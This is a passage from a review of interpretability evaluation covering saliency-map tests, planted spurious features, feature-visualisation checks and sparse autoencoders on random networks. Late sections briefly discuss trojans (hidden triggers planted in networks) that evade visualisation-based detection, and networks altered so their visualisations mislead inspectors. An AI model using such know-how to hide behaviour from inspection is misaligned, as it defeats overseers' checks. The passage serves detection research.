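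Scoring the maps on appearance or asking experts whether they approved of them would not have revealed these problems. Arun and colleagues cite another study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation.

### Maps beside radiologists

In October 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a similar test with a human benchmark. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten conditions on X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same conditions, which showed how closely experts agree. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers tested seven saliency methods on three network architectures and trained 30 networks for each combination.

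Grad-CAM was the best of the seven but did significantly worse than the three radiologists. Ridley reports an average gap in overlap of 24 per cent. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a map with so few cells. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* also reports that the maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

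The maps located disease better when the network was more confident, which suggests that the saliency methods aren't the only cause of the gap. When its confidence is low, the network may be responding to something other than the disease, and a map that marks this will overlap poorly with a radiologist's outline. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from the network.

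Saporta's group released its outlines, and later work has used them to test newer networks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), for example, uses them to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network designed so that its predictions can be explained patch by patch.

A 2025 study of three-dimensional scans, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, reported a much worse result for Grad-CAM. A radiologist looked at 150 Grad-CAM maps for a three-dimensional ResNet, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which network had produced them. He judged that 37 marked the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. The study proposes a competing model, a transformer based on DINOv2 that produces its own maps, and relies on one reader with five years of experience. Even so, a more lenient second reader would be unlikely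 to find that the Grad-CAM maps located lesions well.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from 2026, warns that heatmaps may highlight regions that correlate with a diagnosis but aren't valid evidence of disease. Doctors therefore have good reason not to treat a heatmap as proof. But if the network relies on such a region, an engineer would want the heatmap to mark it. With medical scans, people can rarely tell whether the heatmap has correctly marked what the network used or made an error, because nobody knows what the network relied on.

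### Object detectors

An object detector names each object it finds in a photograph and draws a box around it. A saliency map can therefore explain either an object's name or the position of one side of its box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the randomisation tests to three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each.

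For weight randomisation, they examined 15 random photographs and scored how the maps changed, for instance in texture and in the number of objects highlighted. The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two forms of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two forms of guided backpropagation scored 1.

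Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs, so the method's maps were the same as gradient maps. On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which also kept the SSIM high.

Padmanabhan and colleagues report their results inconsistently. They write that all the methods pass for the detectors, but they state in their captions that Faster R-CNN fails, and they conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight and label tests. The study used 15 photographs and scores assigned by eye, so the safest conclusion is that a method that passes on one architecture may not pass on another.

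### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately built faulty networks. They distinguished faults in the training data, in the network's weights and in the images it receives after training. Their main network had eight layers and told birds from dogs with 94 per cent accuracy.

To plant a misleading cause, they pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained the network on these images. When they then tested it on backgrounds without animals, it classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97 per cent of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

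Adebayo and colleagues then used SSIM to compare the maps of 15 saliency methods with two versions of the correct map. The first version assigns full importance to the background and none to the animal. On this version, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second version weights the background by the map that the method produces for the background alone. On this version, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad moved from second to last to first. Random maps scored close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the misleading background.

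That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores don't show much about any particular method. An edge detector would also do well on the second version, because the bamboo has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it. The correct answer is also less certain than it looks, because the 97 per cent shows that the network can classify by background alone, but not that it ignores the dog when there is one.

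The researchers also tested people. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Each participant saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
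|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Network that learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Network trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the background network didn't highlight what they expected. Some still recommended it, and with integrated gradients the median recommendation was the same as for the sound network. They rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong, which they would have noticed without any maps.

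### A passing method that misses a planted cause

The experiment with wrong labels clearly shows that a method can pass weight randomisation and still not reveal a fault. The experimenters flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, so that some dogs were labelled "bird". For a given image, they compared the maps from two networks, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

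This includes the plain gradient, which passed the 2018 test. An engineer checking gradient maps for mislabelled training images would see much the same map whether or not an image was mislabelled.

One can defend the gradient here because the network may have needed the same features to memorise a wrong label as to learn a right one, as with the shuffled digit labels. The maps also show absolute values. If the network has a single output that is high for one animal and low for the other, taking absolute values would hide a switch from evidence for "dog" to evidence for "bird".

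The network may also not have learned all the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2 per cent. If this figure counts the flipped labels as correct, a network that classified all the other images correctly would have learned only 32 per cent of the flipped ones. It would still classify the rest as "dog", so there would be no reason for the map to change.

These points make the result weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, but they don't help the engineer, because a map can depend on the weights and still not reveal a particular fault. Adebayo and colleagues found similar problems with unfamiliar images. In some cases, the map from a network that had never been trained on such images looked like the map from a network that had.

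### Flaws that nobody suspects

When the researchers compared maps with the background, they already knew that the background was the problem. Someone checking a new network doesn't know the problem in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They again trained networks on partly artificial images with planted signals and verified that the networks relied on those signals. They tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, one that relates a network's output to concepts that people choose and one that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

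None of the three kinds was effective when the user didn't know what to look for. They did especially badly with signals that aren't visible as objects, such as a blurred background. Blur would be hard to spot in a saliency map because the map gives each pixel only a score, and blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels. The map can show that the background mattered, but the viewer has to guess which property of the background the network used.

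Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which saliency maps suggested that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not. These errors matter a great deal if most networks are sound. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10 networks in 100 have a particular flaw, and that the maps suggest it for 8 of those 10 and for 36 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 44 alarms, or 18 per cent, are then real. The method catches most of the flaws, but an engineer who investigated every alarm could still spend most of the time on sound networks.

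*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduces a score for comparing different types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown. Its title is compatible with the opposing view that such explanations may be ineffective, because explanations may differ measurably between a flawed and a sound network even if a person who sees only the flawed one notices nothing wrong.

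### Forcing a network to use a watermark

In the bird and dog images, the network could have used both the animal and the background. Zhou and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They reassigned labels to weaken the connection between the original content and the correct answer, then added a feature to the images, such as a watermark, that predicted the new labels.

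In the extreme case, a coin toss decides whether each X-ray is labelled "healthy" or "sick", and the watermark indicates the result. A network that ignores the watermark can't label more than half of the new images correctly on average, so a network that labels nearly all of them correctly must be using it.

The experimenter also knows where the evidence is. If $q(x)$ is the altered version of image $x$, the pixels that changed are

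$$\phi(x)=\{\,i : q(x)_i\neq x_i\,\}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the effective region, and require it to cover only part of the image. One can then measure how much of a map's total score falls inside it:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\phi(x)}|E_i|}{\sum_i|E_i|}$$

For a watermark that covers 2 per cent of the image, a map of random noise would score about 0.02 and a perfect map 1. A map that scored 0.2 would do ten times better than noise, and the watermark might stand out clearly in it, but four fifths of its attribution would be on pixels that the network had no reason to use. A randomisation test doesn't measure this error.

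*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) trains networks so that a feature is known to matter more to one than to another, then checks whether the saliency maps reflect the difference. The experimenter only has to know which network the feature matters more to, not how much it matters. Some widely used methods were more prone than others to mark unimportant features as important.

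### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. A watermark that always matches the label has sharp edges and a known position, and training does little to make the network use anything else. A chest tube appears in only some cases of pneumothorax, so a network may combine it with real signs of the disease. A faithful map would then divide its score between the tube and the lung, and a doctor might notice only the lung, where they expect to see signs of disease.

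But a planted flaw can also be harder to find than a real one, since a radiologist would recognise a highlighted chest tube at once, while few people would think of background blur. The artificial tests also usually use small networks or altered images, and a method might behave differently on these than on a large network in a hospital.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) acknowledges that current tests may not transfer to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of carefully designed misleading datasets and faulty networks. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic data and networks. It acknowledges that this setup may look primitive, but argues that it lets researchers test a method under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it.

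That defence is more convincing when a method fails the test than when it passes. If a method can't find a watermark that is the network's only useful evidence, there is little reason to trust it to find a chest tube. But finding the watermark shows only that the method can locate a single cause, in one place, that someone has checked the network uses.

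## Are feature visualisations processed like natural images?

A planted watermark can reveal whether a saliency map marks the pixels a network used in a particular photograph. Feature visualisations need a different kind of test, because they are meant to show what a unit responds to in general. If a visualisation shows what excites a unit in photographs, the network should process it in much the same way as those photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens.

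### Comparing activations layer by layer

Suppose a network recognises cats partly through units that respond to paws and fur. Two photographs of cats should then activate many of the same units in the middle layers, and a good visualisation of "cat" should activate many of them too. If the visualisation raises the cat score through quite different units, it shows a way of producing a high score that doesn't occur with photographs of cats.

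Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1. They visualised units in the last layer with the 2017 method. Each of these units stands for one class, so there is no doubt about what it should respond to. The researchers recorded the activations of a whole layer for each image and computed the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. They compared:

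- two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$);
- two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$);
- a photograph and a visualisation of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$).

The first correlation is roughly the highest that a visualisation could be expected to reach, and the second is what unrelated photographs give. The score for each layer places the visualisation between them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

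A score of 1 means a cat visualisation is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a score of 0 means it is only as similar as an aeroplane photograph is.

The researchers examined 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations, and estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years. They therefore drew ten of the 1,000 classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and computed a fraction of the possible comparisons. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified. The random draw prevented cherry-picking of classes, but ten is a small sample.

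The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The point where the rise begins is approximate because the researchers smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers.

The rise near the end is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems, because optimising for the class score forces the activations just before it to become somewhat like those for natural images of that class. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two images can produce similar activations in a late layer even if earlier layers processed them differently.

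They conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They also suggest that this difference in processing may be why photographs help people more than visualisations do.

### How much the low scores show

A visualisation of a cat doesn't need the same colours or fine texture as a photograph of one, so a low score in the early layers, which respond to colour and texture, is not a serious fault. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and base their case on the middle and high layers, which the 2017 article described as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. The score was still close to 0 in many of the middle layers, where a visualisation that captured paws or fur should have scored higher.

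Even an ideal visualisation might not score 1. Photographs of cows often also show meadows, which makes their activations more alike. A visualisation that isolated the cause of a response, as optimised images are supposed to, would show a cow without a meadow, so its activations would be less similar to those of the photographs. This can explain a score below 1 but can't easily explain a score of 0.

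A more serious problem is that the check never compares a visualisation with photographs of *other* classes. As an invented example, two cat photographs might have a correlation of 0.30 in some layer, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.20. A cat visualisation might correlate less with photographs in general, at 0.20 with cats and 0.10 with aeroplanes. Its score would be 0, but its correlation would still be 0.10 higher with cats than with aeroplanes, the same difference as for a cat photograph. The low scores therefore show that the network processes visualisations differently from photographs of their class, but not that the middle layers contain nothing specific to the class.

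The correlation also depends on position. The layer with 802,816 activations has 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions, and the check compares each activation separately. If a channel for fur responds on the left for one image and on the right for another, this lowers the correlation. This also affects photographs, but they usually show one main object, whereas optimised images often repeat the same fragment across the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show whether the same channels respond, regardless of position.

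A reviewer asked whether visualisations might fail only because they are unlike the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed both photographic baselines with less familiar photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but lowers standard networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both sets, two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers.

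The result shows that not every unfamiliar image scrambles the activations. However, it comes from comparing unfamiliar photographs with one another, while the original check compares an unfamiliar kind of image with ordinary photographs. A closer control would compare drawings or paintings of cats with photographs of cats. If a recognisable drawing also scored near 0, the check would be at least partly measuring how photographic an image is. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

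The experiment also covers only the last layer of one network, whereas most of the pictures in the well-known galleries show hidden channels. To visualise a class unit, the optimisation works back through the whole network, which allows many unnatural paths. A channel in an early layer has far fewer layers below it, so its visualisation may well be processed more naturally. One could test this by replacing the class photographs with the channel's natural examples. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

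These points leave good evidence that GoogLeNet processes the class pictures produced by the 2017 method differently from photographs. But results from ten output units can't establish the broader conclusion that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process photographs.

### Two units with the same peak

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt visualisations. Even if activation maximisation worked perfectly, it would find only the image that activates a unit most and, run in reverse, the one that activates it least. Their theorem concerns how well one can predict the unit's response to other images from these two images and their activations.

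Imagine an image with a single pixel, whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Here are two units that each use one ReLU:

$$f_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

| | Black (0) | Dark grey (0.25) | Mid-grey (0.5) | Light grey (0.75) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit, $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

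Both units have a minimum of 0 at black and a maximum of 1 at white, so the same two pictures would describe them both. For mid-grey, however, the first unit is silent and the second is fully active. (The first unit is also at its minimum for dark grey, and the second at its maximum for light grey. Giving the flat parts a very slight slope removes these ties and leaves almost the whole difference at mid-grey.)

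Someone who sees only the pictures has to make one guess, $g$, for mid-grey. This guess is off by $|g|$ for the first unit and by $|1-g|$ for the second. These errors add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. The safest guess is 0.5, halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which anyone could make without looking at the pictures.

If a unit's activation always lies between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$, the midpoint guess $(a+b)/2$ is never off by more than half the range, $(b-a)/2$.

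Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule for turning the pictures into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is a unit of the same kind with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

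What "of the same kind" means depends on what one knows about the unit in advance:

| What one knows about the unit | What its extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No better than the midpoint guess |
| It is made of straight pieces, or its response only ever rises (or only ever falls) as pixels get brighter | No better than the midpoint guess |
| It is convex, so its graph never bends downwards | Some rule may beat the midpoint guess, but no rule can promise an error below a quarter of the range |
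| There is a known limit on how steeply it can change | Whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom, but only if the limit is strict |
| It is linear in several pixels | Exact prediction in some cases only |
| It is linear in a single pixel, or constant | Exact prediction for every image |

So only very simple functions avoid this problem completely. Both grey-pixel units are neural networks whose output is piecewise linear and never falls as the pixel gets brighter, but knowing this doesn't help to tell them apart.

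Linear units with several pixels are an exception, because the regulariser can make a difference. In an image with two pixels, the units $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ are both highest when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both lowest when the colours are swapped. If both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Now add a penalty on the squared distance from a mid-grey image $m$, with strength $\lambda$. For a linear unit with weights $w$, the best image (as long as it stays between black and white) becomes

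$$x^*=m+\frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

The picture now shows the weights. For the first unit, only the first pixel changes from grey, becoming brighter, and for the second unit, only the second pixel changes, becoming darker. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for linear units. The penalty doesn't guarantee this for units deep in a network, which are not linear, but the example shows that a regularised picture can contain information that an unregularised one lacks.

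### What the theorem implies for trained networks

The theorem is about the worst-case error, which is the error for the least favourable unit on the least favourable image. For the two grey-pixel units, guessing that the activation equals the brightness is wrong by 0.5 at mid-grey, as is the midpoint guess. Averaged over all shades of grey, however, the brightness guess is wrong by 0.25 and the midpoint guess by 0.375.

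This advantage almost disappears if the units change more abruptly. If one unit stays at 0 until the pixel is nearly white and the other reaches 1 when the pixel is barely lighter than black, both guesses are wrong by about 0.5 on average. The extremes are therefore less useful the more sharply a unit's response can change between them, and the pictures don't show how sharply it can change.

Geirhos and colleagues defend their counterexamples by arguing that they are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that there are many like them. They admit they don't know how often training does produce them. Finding out would require knowing much more about which functions networks learn from real images, which they leave as an open problem. The earlier example of a unit that responds to static, but whose visualisation would be a plain grey square, also shows that a simple unit can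 have a misleading maximum. But nobody has counted such units in a trained network.

Another reason for caution is that the theorem applies not only to feature visualisations but also, according to Geirhos and colleagues, to natural examples, because two simple functions can agree on their top five or ten images and still differ widely on others. Yet viewers who saw natural examples predicted with considerable success which photographs excite a unit. So an explanation can be useful without any guarantee, if the units in trained networks tend to be better behaved than the theorem allows for.

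Geirhos and colleagues explain human viewers' success in a similar way. A viewer's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit one unit, though it would fail for another with the same extremes. They add that the viewer cannot know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. That is true of a single picture, but one can find out by measuring the unit's response to more photographs.

Misleading units can exist, since Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the visualisations misled viewers while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. This matters to anyone inspecting a network built by someone else, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks.

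The theory suggests that, in ordinary networks, units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had human scores. They started the optimisation from natural examples and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = .001).

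The evidence is weak, as the researchers say. The relationship was clear only for the first few of the 512 steps, and the researchers looked at many cut-offs. A second measure of linearity, based on how far the whole path strays from a straight line, had no relationship with the human scores (0.02, p = .86).

### Newer methods that stay closer to photographs

If unnatural processing is the problem, one remedy is to make visualisations more like photographs. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2017 method, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in high-frequency patterns than photographs have.

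Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r$ (its strength) and a phase $\varphi$ (which determines where its crests fall). MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and optimises only the phases, so the visualisation can't fill up with high frequencies. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

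Fel and colleagues judged the results partly by a plausibility score, which measures how far a visualisation lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. On a ResNet, MACO's distance was 1,248 and the 2017 method's was 1,837 (lower is better). This test is similar to the layer-similarity check in *Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos and colleagues, but it has no score for real photographs to show what a good distance would be, and no breakdown by layer. Fel and colleagues cite the preprint of that paper among the criticisms of feature visualisation, but they don't report its check.

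Their other measurements show a trade-off between realism and class score. On one vision transformer, removing MACO's random crops and added noise more than doubled the images' class score, from about 5 to 12, but made the images less plausible. The more natural images were thus further from the maximum score, which is the goal of activation maximisation. Fel and colleagues also warn that realistic images need not explain a network well. A visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading feature that the network has learned.

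In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) compared the internal activations of their generated images with those of natural images, and reported that the generated images follow natural activation paths. They presented this as a reply to earlier claims that unnatural activations make feature visualisation untrustworthy. Of the newer methods discussed here, theirs has the evidence closest to the layer-similarity check.

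However, natural activations didn't make the method good at finding planted faults. Tagade and Rumbelow later entered a contest to find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. They changed their objective for the contest because maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the stronger natural features of the class. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they still expected their method to be hard to use to find trojans on a large scale.

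*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) went further and replaced activation maximisation with a method that adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of about 50 real photographs. If a channel has the activations 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 at four positions in the generated image, and the photographs' sorted activations are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, each position gets the target with the same rank. The targets are therefore 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the 0.9, for example, has to fall to 0.5. This discourages repeating the same fragment across the image, because the repetition would cause more high activations than a photograph does.

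VITAL's class pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29 per cent of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. MACO did much better in its original tests, where other networks recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the pictures it made for a ResNet. The two studies used different versions of the network and different settings, so some of VITAL's lead may come from how well each team tuned the methods.

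Tests on hidden units show a similar sign. For 90 units in ResNet-50, images from the 2017 method excited the unit more than its top natural examples in only 31 per cent of comparisons, compared with 56 per cent for VITAL. The 2017 method is designed to maximise activation, so it should have done better, and on GoogLeNet it did.

The main evaluation of VITAL doesn't include the layer-similarity check. VITAL would probably do well on it because it optimises something very similar, but that similarity would also make a good score less informative. Görgün and colleagues make the same point about one of their realism measures, which they say is aligned with their objective. The check would still test something that VITAL doesn't optimise directly, because it compares activations position by position, whereas VITAL matches only their distribution.

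VITAL also raises the older question of whether a picture depends on the unit it is supposed to explain. To visualise a class, the method picks reference photographs by their labels and matches activations below the final layer, without using the weights of the class unit. Replacing those weights with random numbers should therefore leave the picture unchanged. The picture shows what the lower layers detect in typical photographs of the class, and the class unit may use only part of that.

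For hidden units, VITAL weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so the visualisation does depend on the unit. When Görgün and colleagues tried this for classes too, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, was reduced mainly to the cap. They describe the choice of whether to weight as a trade-off between being easy to interpret and being faithful to the network's reasoning. The weighting is also risky because they compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, and several versions of that method barely depend on the class.

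Geirhos and colleagues give an example of a picture that would pass their check and still mislead. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a unit may respond to the grass rather than the cows. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would be processed like a photograph, but the viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Methods that copy the statistics of photographs are especially likely to produce this kind of picture.

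### Exploring with pictures and confirming by other means

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, but relying on other evidence to confirm what the pictures suggest. They also want researchers to look at natural examples alongside the visualisations and to run the layer-similarity check on any new method. They advise regulators against relying on visualisations to inspect a network that someone else has trained.

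Natural examples would pass the check almost automatically because they are photographs. But they can't replace a test of the hypothesis, since the top examples for the grass unit would also be full of cows. To test whether this unit detects cows, one could measure its response to cows on a beach and to empty meadows, and include photographs that activate it only moderately. If the unit responds to the meadows but not to the cows on the beach, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the visualisation clearly shows a cow.

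## Explanations of units in untrained networks

Randomising a network's weights can also test explanations of units and features. If a method's pictures or descriptions are as readable for a network with random weights as for the trained one, their readability is not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

### Feature visualisations without a random baseline

A simple way to test activation maximisation would be to visualise the same channels in a trained GoogLeNet and in copies with random weights, using the same settings, and give viewers the two-photograph task for both. None of the feature visualisation studies discussed so far makes this comparison systematically. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) surveys methods that give plausible explanations for random networks. It covers saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and several others, but not activation maximisation.

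We can partly predict how the pictures of trained and random units would differ. A first-layer filter is linear before its ReLU, so with a penalty on the distance from grey, its picture shows its weights. The picture would therefore be an edge or a patch of colour for a trained filter, and coloured static for a random one. In deeper layers the difference may be harder to see, because the 2017 settings favour coarse patterns and natural colours. A random unit might produce a soft, naturally coloured texture that a viewer could mistake for a texture detector's picture.

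In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared features from sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's vision transformer with features from autoencoders that had the same design but random weights. For each feature, they showed photographs that activate it to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the photographs by eye. Only the autoencoder was random, so every photograph still passed through a trained network.

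### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations $x$ as

$$x\approx\sum_j z_jd_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. In language models, researchers usually illustrate a feature with the text passages that activate it most, much as they illustrate a unit in an image network with natural examples. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so a second language model often writes the feature descriptions.

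Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The study compared five versions of each model:

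| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All the weights, drawn from bell curves with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All the weights except those that convert tokens into numbers and back |
| Step 0 | All the weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | Only the embeddings, which are fresh noise at every occurrence of a token |

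A Llama model with 70 billion weights described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then received passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to predict whether those were the tokens that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the average scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Sixteen sampled features from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and five from the control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why an earlier study of single-layer transformers by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that such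 scores separated trained from random networks.

Features from the random networks differed from those of the trained network and tended to respond to a single token, regardless of its meaning. One feature from an untrained network responded to "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, a student's papers and the papers for a vehicle. Another responded to "Stark" in the names of an orchestra, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. A feature from a late layer of the trained network responded to the beginnings of different surnames, including Dunham and Jolie.

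Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature activates on only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An average score hides this difference because "the word *papers*" counts as much as a description of something more abstract.

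### Structure that comes in with the data

A readable feature in an untrained network can reflect real information rather than an artefact. The feature for "papers", for example, correctly shows that the layer's activations contain information about this word. They contain it without any training because every occurrence of a given token enters the network as the same list of numbers.

A short calculation shows how the information can get through a random layer. Suppose that the incoming activations are $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ has only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

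$$Wx=(WD)z$$

Changing the directions leaves $z$ unchanged. If its fifth entry was non-zero only for "papers", it still is, so an autoencoder trained on the new activations could find the same feature in a new direction.

This argument covers only the linear steps. A ReLU could damage the structure or create more. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU, and found that the outputs were easier to describe with a few features at a time than the inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open how much of the result for language models comes from the text and how much from the network. In the control, scores fell to chance when tokens no longer had consistent embeddings, which suggests that the text matters a great deal.

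How well a random network does also depends on the concept, and it is hardest to beat when the concept is almost explicit in the input. In a study of chess-playing networks, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language already divides many concepts into rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare.

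*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from a network's activations, in this case the coordinates of places from their names. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation using the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the names had passed through transformer layers with random weights. It did clearly better on the last layers of the trained network than on those of the random ones. The relevant quantity is how much the trained layers improve on the random ones, because a comparison with random guessing would also credit the trained layers with all the geographical information already in the embeddings.

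### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs captured 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

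Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, each feature's direction is random and fixed, and the autoencoder learns only when to activate it. In the second, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature, and the autoencoder learns the directions. In the third, each direction starts out random and can change during training, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at least 0.8.

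The table shows the results for one design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The probing score is how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. The editing score measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French.

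| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions that stay near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

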